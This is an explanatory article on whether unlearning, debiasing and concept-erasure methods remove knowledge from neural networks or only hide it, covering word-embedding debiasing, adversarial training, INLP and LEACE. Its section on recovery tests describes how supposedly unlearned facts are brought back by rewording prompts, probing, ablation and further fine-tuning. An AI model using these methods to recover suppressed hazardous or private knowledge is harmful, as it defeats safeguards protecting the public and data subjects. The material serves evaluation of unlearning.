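# Suppression versus removal of knowledge and capabilities in neural networks

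## What it means to hide or remove something in a neural network

Neural networks learn from examples, and they often learn more than their developers want. A network may pick up a stereotype about which jobs women do, a private person's phone number, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers in fairness, privacy and AI safety have developed methods for removing such things from a network after training or keeping them out from the start.

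These methods can have two different results. *Removal* leaves the network no closer to having the unwanted knowledge or capability than a network that never learned it. *Suppression* stops the network from showing it but leaves the means to produce it inside. Someone who asks the network a few questions will often see no difference between the two, but someone who downloads it and trains it further may see a large one.

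The confusion is easy to fall into because deletion is simple in a database, where someone can find a record and erase it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a trained model has no such records, so nobody can cleanly find one training example among the model's numbers and delete it.

### Weights, activations and outputs

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists passed between layers are the *activations*, which the network computes afresh for each input. The last layer produces the *output*, which is a score for each class in an image classifier, or a probability for each possible next piece of text in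 a language model.

Suppose a language model has learned from its training text that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. If a user asks which famous band started there, the model answers "Oasis". Its developer wants to remove this fact and *fine-tunes* the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples, in this case questions about the Boardwalk, each with the reply "I don't know". Soon the model gives that reply every time.

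The fine-tuning may have removed the link between the club and the band from the weights. Or it may have left those weights much as they were, so that activations in the middle layers still represent Oasis and a small adjustment in later layers turns this into "I don't know". The fine-tuning scored only the reply, so it did not favor either outcome. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) calls the units responsible for hiding knowledge "spurious unlearning neurons". They learn something new that blocks the display of the old knowledge. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts methods for language models by intended effect, classifies training on replies like "I don't know" as suppression.

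A network's outputs cannot show whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) is the list of activations just before the last step and g is the last step. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that a treated network can match a retrained one in f on every item of the data and still differ from it in h. This can happen when g gives zero weight to some direction in h, because the activations can then vary along that direction without changing the output.

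The theorem shows only that such networks can exist, but there is also good evidence that ordinary language models, which nobody has tried to make forget anything, hold facts they fail to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three modestly sized open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell right answers from wrong ones, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs, one right answer and one wrong, in which the right one scored higher. The classifier beat every score based on the models' output probabilities, by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% in one model to 57% in another. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The model's output probabilities put BMW far ahead, but the classifier, using the same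 model's activations, ranked Volvo Buses first. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), the source of the Oasis fact, reports a similar finding in much larger models, without looking inside them. It counts a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model can also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them unless they could reason before answering. Some of the "encoded" facts may be good guesses from context. Even so, a wrong answer or an "I don't know" is weak evidence that the fact is absent.

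### Four kinds of recovery test

A recovery test is any attempt to bring back what a developer claims to have removed. The four common kinds need different access to the model, and success means something different in each.

*Prompting* requires only the ability to send text and read replies, which every customer has. The tester asks about the Boardwalk in other words, in another language, or in the middle of a longer text. This does not change the weights, so if the model answers "Oasis", the answer came from the weights, the prompt or a lucky guess. If the tester can rule out the prompt and a guess, the knowledge was not removed. A negative result is much weaker evidence, since another wording might have worked. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which covers six unlearning methods and three models, reports that changing the prompt alone recovered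 much of the supposedly lost knowledge.

*Probing* requires access to the model's activations, which means having a copy of the weights or working for the company that has them. The tester runs questions through the model and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the answers from the activations. If a probe finds "Oasis" in a model that replies "I don't know", the information reaches at least the middle layers, but this does not show that the model can use it. A probe can also learn the answers from its own training examples, so Gekhman and colleagues excluded the facts they tested from the probe's training data.

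*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much cited example of the use of probes. It examined a version of the Llama-2 language model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. By Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, the model's familiarity with the books had fallen by 77%. Yet probes read the right answers to easy two-choice questions from the fine-tuned model as accurately as from the original. Image classifiers behave in much the same way. *Erase at the Core* (2026) describes two studies in which researchers retrained only the final classifier of a treated network and easily recovered its accuracy on the "forgotten" images.

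*Ablation* means switching off some of a network's weights or activations and watching what changes, so the tester must be able to alter the network's internals. If switching off a few neurons makes the Boardwalk model output "Oasis" again, those neurons were suppressing the fact, which was still stored in the network. Ablation can also locate knowledge. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, switched off twenty features that responded to birds in an image classifier. Accuracy on birds fell by 95 to 99 percentage points, while accuracy on everything else changed by less than one.

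Jang and colleagues then ran the reverse operation on networks that had "unlearned" birds. They copied the bird features from the original network, amplified them, and wrote them into the unlearned one. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100%. They take this as proof of suppression, which seems to me too strong a conclusion because the test brings in the features from the original network.

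The result shows that the later layers can still turn bird features into the right label, but not whether the treated network would compute those features itself from a picture of a bird.

*Relearning* requires the ability to train the model further, which anyone who downloads the weights has and some companies sell as a service. The tester trains the model a little and watches how fast the lost knowledge returns. What this shows depends heavily on the training data. If training on cookery recipes brings back "Oasis", the model must still have contained the fact, because the recipes could not have taught it. But if the data mention the Boardwalk, the model may simply have learned the fact again. Lynch and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the whole text, and its familiarity rose close to that of the original Llama-2. Some of that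 increase is surely recovery and some is new learning, but the experiment cannot show how much of each.

### The never-trained control

Comparing the treated model with one that never had the knowledge would settle the question. This *never-trained control*, which some papers call the oracle or the retrained model, is trained in the same way but without the target material. A control rarely scores zero. It gets half of two-choice questions right by chance, and a model that has never read about the Boardwalk might still guess Oasis, a famous band from the same city. Removal therefore means that the treated model does no better than the control on the same test. Lynch and colleagues had only the original model to compare with, so their probing result doesn't show how many of the easy questions a model could answer without having read the books.

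Yong and colleagues used a careful control in small image classifiers. They trained ten networks from scratch without one class of images, changing only the random starting point, to measure how much such networks differ from one another. They then compared activations on the missing class, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same geometry. A retrained network scored 0.80 against the others, while the original network, which had seen the class, scored 0.58 against the retrained networks. A network treated with an unlearning method called SCRUB appeared to have forgotten the class perfectly, getting every image of it wrong and 99% of the rest right. But it scored 0.52, so by this measure it was less similar to the retrained networks than the original network was.

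Distance from the control does not necessarily mean that knowledge remains. Another method in the same comparison scored 0.02, and it had badly damaged the network, whose accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep fell to 28%. Yong and colleagues also do not treat a result within the range of the controls as proof of complete forgetting, only as an absence of evidence that forgetting is incomplete.

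Training a second large language model from scratch as a control is often far too expensive. Retraining a network that has already been trained on general data is cheaper, but it can make the comparison misleading. Jang and colleagues built such a control without bird pictures, and their restoration test raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to over 95%. They attribute this to the earlier training, which had already supplied features good enough to recognise birds, although the features imported during the test may explain part of the increase.

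Their definition of deletion, which requires class-specific representations to vanish from every layer, also differs from one based on a control. A network that has never seen a bird might still group birds together, because wings and feathers resemble things it has seen. A definition based on a control would therefore not count such grouping as a failure to delete.

### What exactly should be gone

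A control also forces a decision about what to leave out of the training data, and "removal" may refer to four different targets.

- An *attribute* is a property, such as a person's gender, that somebody can read from the activations.
- A *training example* is a single item of data: one web page, one patient's scan.
- A *fact* is something that many examples may state, or that none states outright.
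- A *skill* is the ability to do a kind of task, such as finding flaws in software.

In the Boardwalk case, a developer could leave a single web page describing the gig out of the training data, but the model could still learn the fact if other pages repeat it. Leaving out every page that states the fact is harder, and the model might still infer it from old concert listings. In either case, the model would still be able to answer questions about British bands.

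Bogen and colleagues draw similar lines. They call what the training data literally contain *observed information*, and what a model can derive from them *latent information*. If one text states that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even if no text states this. They call skills and broad ideas such as "Spiderman" *higher-order concepts*, but admit that the border with latent information is somewhat arbitrary. Retraining without the data acts directly only on observed information. Their scheme does not include attributes, and it is hard to see what the control for an attribute would be, since gender, for example, appears in nearly everything that people write about people.

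### Why neither secures the other

Bogen and colleagues use "removal" to mean training a new model without certain items in the training data, or using a procedure that gives the same guarantee or approximates it. They use "suppression" for any method aimed at a model's outputs, including further training, which changes the model, and output filters, which don't. Their central argument is that developers and lawmakers treat removal and suppression as interchangeable, although doing one does not accomplish the other.

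Suppressing knowledge does not remove it. If a filter on the Boardwalk model blocks any reply naming Oasis, users stop seeing the answer, but the weights do not change. The filter does not help if a law requires the data to be deleted, as some interpret the European right to erasure. It also adds a copy of the knowledge. For example, a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the whole system may still contain knowledge that the developer has removed from the model.

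Removal also does not guarantee suppression, because a model may still produce information that was removed from its training data. It might generate a phone number that its developer deleted, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. It might also infer a patient's illness without having seen that patient's records, by drawing on the records of similar people once a user supplies an address and a few personal details. These two cases are hypothetical, but Bogen and colleagues give a real one. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained on Creative Commons images that included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

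CommonCanvas is weaker evidence than it first appears that a model can infer content missing from its training data. Its training set included people's own photographs, some of them showing Mickey Mouse, so the model had seen him. The case shows how hard it is to decide which data to leave out. If developers remove too little, the model can still produce the character, but if they remove everything about cartoon mice, it loses much that nobody objected to. Bogen and colleagues grant that removal can make similar outputs less likely, and argue only that it doesn't guarantee they won't appear. Experiments are needed to measure how much less likely they become.

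Whether a developer needs suppression or removal depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues think that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough to keep harmful knowledge from users. Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many cases outputs are what people care about. That may be reasonable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. But if the company publishes the weights, they do not include the filter, and anyone who wants the Boardwalk answer can probe the model, ablate parts of it or train it further.

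## Gender bias in word embeddings

Fairness researchers were early to encounter the difference between hiding information and removing it, in their case information about gender. In 2016 a team from Boston University and Microsoft Research published a method for removing gender stereotypes from a popular set of word embeddings, and proved that it worked by their own measure. Three years later two researchers at Bar-Ilan University recovered most of the gender information from the edited embeddings.

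### Words as lists of numbers

A *word embedding* is a table that assigns each word a vector, or list of numbers. A program learns the table from a large body of text by tracking which words occur near which others, so words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Developers then use the table to represent word meanings in other software, such as search engines or CV screeners. Today's language models compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, but a fixed table is easier to study because all its information about a word is in one vector.

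Researchers usually scale each vector to length 1 and measure the similarity of two words by their vectors' inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. "Man" minus "woman" gives nearly the same vector as "king" minus "queen", so simple arithmetic can answer "man is to king as woman is to what?"

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. The same arithmetic that found "queen" also completed the analogy in their paper's title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They measured a word's bias by its projection on the direction "he minus she", which is the inner product of the word's vector with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A positive result means that the word is closer to "he", a negative one that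 it is closer to "she", and zero that it is equally close to both. To remove the bias, they combined ten such pairs, including "mother" and "father", into one gender direction.

The measure agreed fairly well with human judgment. The projections had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

### Deleting the gender direction

The stronger of Bolukbasi and colleagues' two methods, *hard debiasing*, first neutralises each gender-neutral word by subtracting the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction and scaling the rest back to length 1. If g is the gender direction, the word vector w becomes (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖. The method then equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", giving both words the same component outside the gender direction and opposite components along it. Words that are gendered by definition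 keep their gender. They listed 218 of these from dictionary definitions, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 out of 3 million, and treated every other word as neutral.

In an invented example, three numbers represent each word. "He" and "she" differ only in the first number, which is 0.6 for "he" and −0.6 for "she", so "he minus she" is (1.2, 0, 0).

| Word | Before | After neutralising |
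|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.28, 0.96, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (−0.28, 0.768, 0.576) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| captain | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | (0, 0, 1) |

The projection of "nurse" starts at −0.28 × 1.2 = −0.336. Neutralising sets the first number to 0 and divides the others by 0.96, so the projection becomes 0. The projection of every neutral word in a real embedding also becomes 0. After neutralising and equalising, a neutral word has no component along the gender direction and the two words of an equalised pair differ only along that direction, so the neutral word is equally similar to both.

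The edited embedding also did well on tests whose results the algebra did not guarantee. Crowd workers found stereotypes in 19% of the top 150 analogies that the original embedding generated for "he" and "she", and in 6% of those from the edited embedding. The edited embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point.

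Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that bias could also affect the similarity between gender-neutral words, which they called indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. After debiasing, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations nearest to "softball". But the researchers had no ground truth for how close such words should be, so they gave examples instead of measuring indirect bias across the whole vocabulary.

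Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, dealt with gender during training instead. They started from GloVe, a standard method that fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together, and changed its training objective to J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E. J_G is the usual GloVe objective. J_D rewards a large difference between male and female words in one reserved number of each vector, and J_E penalises neutral words whose other numbers have a component along the gender direction. The λs set the weight of the added terms. Users who don't want gender information can then drop the reserved number. The average projection of occupation words onto the gender direction was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in this version, called GN-GloVe, and 0.019 after hard debiasing.

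### Why the groups stayed together

Both methods reduced the projection, and Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, asked whether anything else in the vectors still revealed gender. They excluded inherently gendered words such as "mother" and "queen", which left 26,189 words for the hard-debiased embedding and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They used the original embeddings to label the remaining words as male- or female-biased, then tried to recover those labels from the debiased vectors.

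They used an algorithm to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters by similarity alone. They then counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally been male-biased, and checked whether this share still correlated with the word's own original bias. Finally, they trained a nonlinear classifier, which can draw curved boundaries between groups, on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000.

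| Test | Original embedding | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of original bias with male neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on 4,000 new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

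Both embeddings scored well above the roughly 50% that guessing would give on the clustering and classifier tests, so most of the gender signal survived. Which embedding did better depends on the test. GN-GloVe showed less gender signal in clustering, but the classifier's accuracy on it fell by only two percentage points.

The invented vectors show why. Neutralising changes the similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" only from 0.82 to 0.80, and that of "nurse" and "captain" from −0.08 to 0. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". In the real embedding, the method removes one direction out of 300, and the average occupation had a component of only 0.08 along it. For two such words, the gender direction contributes about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to a similarity with a maximum of 1. Its share of the similarity is larger where words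 have little else in common, and Bolukbasi and colleagues put it at 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". Most distances between neutral words barely moved. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) helps to explain what the 2016 method did remove. It shows that, under certain conditions, deleting the gender direction is equivalent to training on text that is unbiased with respect to the words that define that direction. The method can therefore match a control that was never trained on biased text, but only for bias relative to those words. In such text, "nurse" would favor neither "he" nor "she", but it could still often appear beside "receptionist" and "caregiver".

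Gonen and Goldberg compared each debiased embedding only with its biased counterpart, not with one that had never learned stereotypes, so their percentages are hard to read as amounts of bias. An embedding without stereotypes would probably not score 50% either. Their most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and their most male-biased words included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about clothing and motherhood would cluster separately from words about sport in almost any embedding, so some of the 92.5% clustering accuracy must reflect subject matter. The neighbour test on professions is less open to this objection, though words for similar professions will also share topics.

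Even so, the central finding stands. Removing the component along the gender direction did not remove the gender information, because the remaining components still predicted it. Later erasure methods provably prevent any linear classifier from recovering the targeted attribute, but the proofs don't cover nonlinear classifiers like the one used here.

### A fresh classifier succeeds where the adversary failed

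Gonen and Goldberg suspected that *adversarial training*, in which a second network tries to detect the attribute during training, would hide bias in the same way if it relied on the same gender direction. They did not test this on embeddings, but Elazar and Goldberg had already tested the technique on networks that process tweets (*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, 2018).

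Elazar and Goldberg's network had an encoder, which turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier that used the vector for a harmless task, such as deciding whether the tweet was positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vector. Training adjusted the encoder to help the task classifier and make the adversary fail. The data was balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. The race labels were rough ones that an earlier project had inferred from users' locations and the words in their tweets.

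The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there, so by the usual standard the training worked. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors. In the test on sentiment and race, the new classifier reached 56.0% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for the adversary, which had the same architecture and data.

| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
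|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the signal, more for race than for gender or age. On 166,000 tweets not used in training, the fresh classifier detected race even better, at 59.7%. Using five adversaries at once lowered the original 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting removed the signal completely.

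Elazar and Goldberg found the gap surprising and did not fully explain it. A likely reason is that the encoder and the adversary change together, so the encoder only has to produce vectors that the adversary cannot classify at that moment. Once the encoder stops changing, a new classifier can learn to detect whatever signal is left.

Part of the leak was specific to the dataset. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up co-written by Elazar, applied the gender and age classifiers to other tweets, blogs and hotel reviews. Accuracy was mostly close to 50%, even for encoders trained without an adversary. The classifiers had learned patterns found in one sample of Twitter users, which would not bias decisions about anyone else. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race or dispute that adversarial training can fail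 to remove an attribute. Their result means that a probe needs testing on new people as well as new sentences.

There is one small test of adversarial training on embeddings themselves. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) repeated the clustering test on an embedding of 1,312 words, trained on the text of *Metamorphosis*. Clusters matched gender 99.4% of the time at first, 88.9% after the 2016 method and 66% after adversarial training. This is encouraging, but Kenna did not check whether the embedding was still useful after adversarial training, and damage to the embedding would also make clusters match gender less often.

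### Whether leftover gender matters depends on the use

The 2016 method, hard debiasing, removed gender bias as it defined it, and Gonen and Goldberg themselves call it a perfect solution to the problem of removing the gender direction from neutral words. It also reduced bias in at least one application. Zhao and colleagues tested embeddings in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe embeddings, the program scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit a stereotype, such as a male CEO, than on the same sentences with the pronoun's gender swapped. Hard debiasing cut this gap to 15.7 points, and GN-GloVe cut it to 20.5, or 16.1 without the number it reserves for gender.

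Gonen and Goldberg were worried about a different use, such as a CV classifier that learns from stereotyped words to prefer men. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested a similar use in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, with a network that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the network recognised the right occupation, averaged over 28 occupations. The gap was 0.091 with the original embedding and rose to 0.119 with the 2016 method.

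Their explanation is that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and the noisy gender components of those words had been masking the signal from words like "he" and "she". Removing these components from only the neutral words made that signal easier to detect. When they deleted the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she", the gap fell to 0.069 with almost no loss of accuracy. The accuracy of a gender probe followed the same order, at 0.86 for the original embedding, 0.88 for the 2016 method and 0.66 for the stricter version.

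So the same edit halved the gap in one program and widened it in another, which a measurement on the embedding alone would not have predicted. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) found no reliable link across hundreds of models between a standard embedding measure and bias in applications. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that embedding measures and application measures had often captured different biases. After matching the word lists, they found moderate to high correlations for some applications and almost none for others.

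*It's How You Ask* (2026) found that, in the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, a probe could predict the gender of the name at the end of a message with up to 0.717 accuracy, but changing the name did not affect the model's outputs.

Complete removal can even do harm. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied tables of personal data and chest X-rays rather than text, and report that most well-known methods still fail to remove demographic information. When removal does succeed and a disease is more common in one group, the network must flag the same share of people in both groups, so it makes extra errors in at least one of them. On one benchmark, removal lowered a probe's score for group membership from 0.77 to 0.52, but the gap in error rates between groups grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Removing only the group information that the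 true outcome did not account for kept that gap at 0.03, although the probe still scored 0.68.

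## Concept erasure proved only against linear classifiers

The 2016 debiasing method deleted a gender direction that its designers had defined in advance from word pairs, but the rest of each vector still contained information about gender. Later researchers used data to find the directions to delete. Their approach, called *concept erasure*, edits a network's activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. The best-known method, LEACE, has been proved to work, but only against linear classifiers.

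### Deleting one direction after another

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) in 2020. INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, such as gender, from the activations. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, so its weights form a direction, and only changes along that direction affect its prediction. INLP then subtracts each activation vector's component along that direction, which makes this classifier useless. It repeats both steps on the resulting vectors until new classifiers do little better than guessing.

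Each deletion also removes whatever else the network had stored along the same direction, and these losses add up. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) used INLP to erase each word's grammatical role from the language model BERT. With 41 possible roles, this took 779 projections. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but deleting the same number of random directions lowered it even further, to 4.7%. The experiment therefore shows only that BERT cannot work with most of its activations missing, not that it relies on grammar.

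### When no linear predictor beats a constant

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition under which linear erasure is complete. Let X be the activation vector and Z the class, such as male or female. A linear predictor f(x) = b + Ax turns an activation vector into a score for each class, and a loss L measures how bad those scores are. The definition of complete erasure covers every *convex* loss, meaning one whose graph bends upward. Squared error and cross-entropy, two standard training losses, are both convex.

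X *linearly guards* Z if, for every such loss, X is among the worst possible inputs for predicting Z:

X ∈ argmax over X′ of [ min over b, A of E[L(b + AX′, Z)] ]

Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear predictor of the class Z from the activations X does better than the best constant predictor if and only if every class has the same mean activation vector, so that E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for each class z. A constant predictor outputs the same scores whatever X is.

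One half of the proof takes a few lines. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality applies: the average loss over many predictions is at least the loss of the average prediction. Within class z, this gives

E[L(b + AX, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + A·E[X | Z = z], z).

If all classes share the same mean, the right-hand side becomes L(b + A·E[X], z), which is the loss of a constant predictor that outputs b + A·E[X] for every input. Averaging over the classes shows that the linear predictor does no better than this constant.

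The other half of the proof uses cross-entropy. If a constant is the best linear predictor, no small change to A can lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to A is zero. That derivative is zero only if the class means are equal. Intuitively, if the means differed, tilting the predictor slightly towards the difference would lower the loss.

The theorem explains why INLP needs so many rounds. With two classes, the only direction that must be removed is the difference between their means. A trained classifier's direction usually differs from this one, so after INLP removes it, part of the difference between the means remains, and the next classifier can use it.

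### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits make the class means equal, including the useless one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does it while moving the activations as little as possible on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

1. *Whiten.* Subtract the overall mean and multiply by W, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates correlate.
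2. *Project.* In this rescaled space, P picks out the part of the vector that lies in directions correlated with the class.
3. *Unwhiten.* W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector.

Whitening lets LEACE use correlations between coordinates to reduce how much erasure changes the representation. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the first of two coordinates is a coin flip, 1 or −1, that is unrelated to the class. The second is the coin flip plus the class label, which is also 1 or −1. Setting the second coordinate to zero erases the class with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which also erases the class completely but with an average squared change of 1.

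LEACE also deletes far fewer directions than INLP. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some information that classifiers could detect. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased grammatical roles with LEACE, BERT's accuracy fell to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% after deleting the same number of random directions, so this time at least part of the drop comes from losing grammatical information.

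Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to BERT's activations for short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, could then predict gender no better than chance. An existing profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it recognised the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158. This can happen because LEACE equalises the mean activations of all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

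### Four points that defeat the guarantee

Data can still contain a lot of information about class when the class means are equal. For example, if class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both classes have the mean (0, 0). The data already satisfy the theorem's condition, so LEACE would leave all four points unchanged.

Suppose A has the label 1 and B the label −1, and a linear predictor outputs c(x₁ + x₂). Its average squared error is 1 + 2c², which is lowest at c = 0, where the output is always 0. But the product x₁x₂ is 1 for both points in A and −1 for both in B, so a classifier that can compute this product separates the classes perfectly.

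A linear rule can still do better than chance here if it makes a yes-or-no decision. The rule "choose A if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" gets three of the four points right and misses only (−1, −1). This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses. The number of wrong decisions is not a convex loss, because each one counts the same however far the score is from the threshold. Ordinary training would not find this rule, since logistic regression minimises a convex loss and would converge to a constant prediction.

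The rule is consistent with another result of Belrose and colleagues, which guarantees equal average scores but not equal decisions. In an appendix, they prove that equal means are equivalent to *statistical parity* for linear predictors, meaning that the average output is the same in every class. The sum x₁ + x₂ averages 0 in both classes, since its values are 2 and −2 in class A and 0 and 0 in class B. But half of class A scores above the threshold of 1, and none of class B does. An employer who shortlists everyone above a cut-off could therefore still treat two groups very differently after perfect linear erasure.

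### Information that a classifier can use

The four points carry complete information about the class, but a linear predictor can't use any of it. Yilun Xu and colleagues gave this idea a measure in 2020, *V-information*, which depends on a chosen family V of predictors. Belrose and colleagues restate it as

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

H_V(Z | X) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach using X, and H_V(Z) is the lowest without X. With two equally common classes, H_V(Z) is 1 bit. In the four-point example, linear predictors cannot get below 1 bit even with X, so V-information is 0. If V also includes predictors that multiply the coordinates, H_V(Z | X) falls to 0 and V-information is 1 bit.

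V-information can increase from one layer of a network to the next, whereas no processing can increase ordinary mutual information. If a layer computes x₁x₂, a linear classifier can read the class from its output even though it could not read it from its input. Network layers are nonlinear and can compute such products, so after a concept is linearly erased at one layer, a linear classifier may still recover it from later layers.

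Belrose and colleagues therefore developed *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE to every layer in order, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed. INLP cannot be used this way because the accumulated damage turns the model's output into gibberish. Scrubbing prevents a concept from being linearly readable at any layer, but it does not remove nonlinear traces. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to store the concept in a nonlinear form.

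### What nonlinear probes recover

In practice, the remaining nonlinear traces hold nearly all the information about the erased concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) repeated the biography experiment with a small neural network as the probe. After LEACE, logistic regression had dropped to chance, but the neural probe still identified gender 98.6% of the time. The paper also tested word embeddings and tweets labelled by dialect (African-American or Standard American English), which the dataset treats as a label for race.

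| Concept and data | Guessing | Original | After LEACE | After LEOPARD | Usefulness, original and after LEOPARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in word embeddings | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 51.8% (125 of 300 dimensions kept) | Agreement with human similarity ratings: 0.70, 0.64 |
| Gender in biographies | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 55.9% (150 of 768 kept) | Occupation accuracy: 80.0%, 65.5% |
| Race in tweets | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 57.2% (15 of 300 kept) | Sentiment accuracy: 75.8%, 70.2% |

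In each case, LEACE did what the theorem guarantees, but it had very little effect on a nonlinear classifier, which the theorem does not cover.

### Nonlinear erasure and its price

LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, makes the whole distribution of activations similar across classes, whereas LEACE equalises only the means. It searches for a projection that keeps a fixed number of dimensions and minimises a statistical distance between the classes. The version in the table applies LEACE first. Keeping fewer dimensions erases more of the concept but also more of the other information. In the biographies, keeping 250 dimensions left gender at 59.7% and occupation at 70.1%, while keeping 50 left both at 54.1%.

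The loss for occupation is so large because some of the information about gender is also information about occupation. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this overlap. They score a concept by how much a probe improves on the best constant predictor, erase a different concept with LEACE, and see how far the score falls. They report that separating the overlapping concepts before erasure raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by about 22 points on average, and left about as much of the unwanted concept as erasure without this step.

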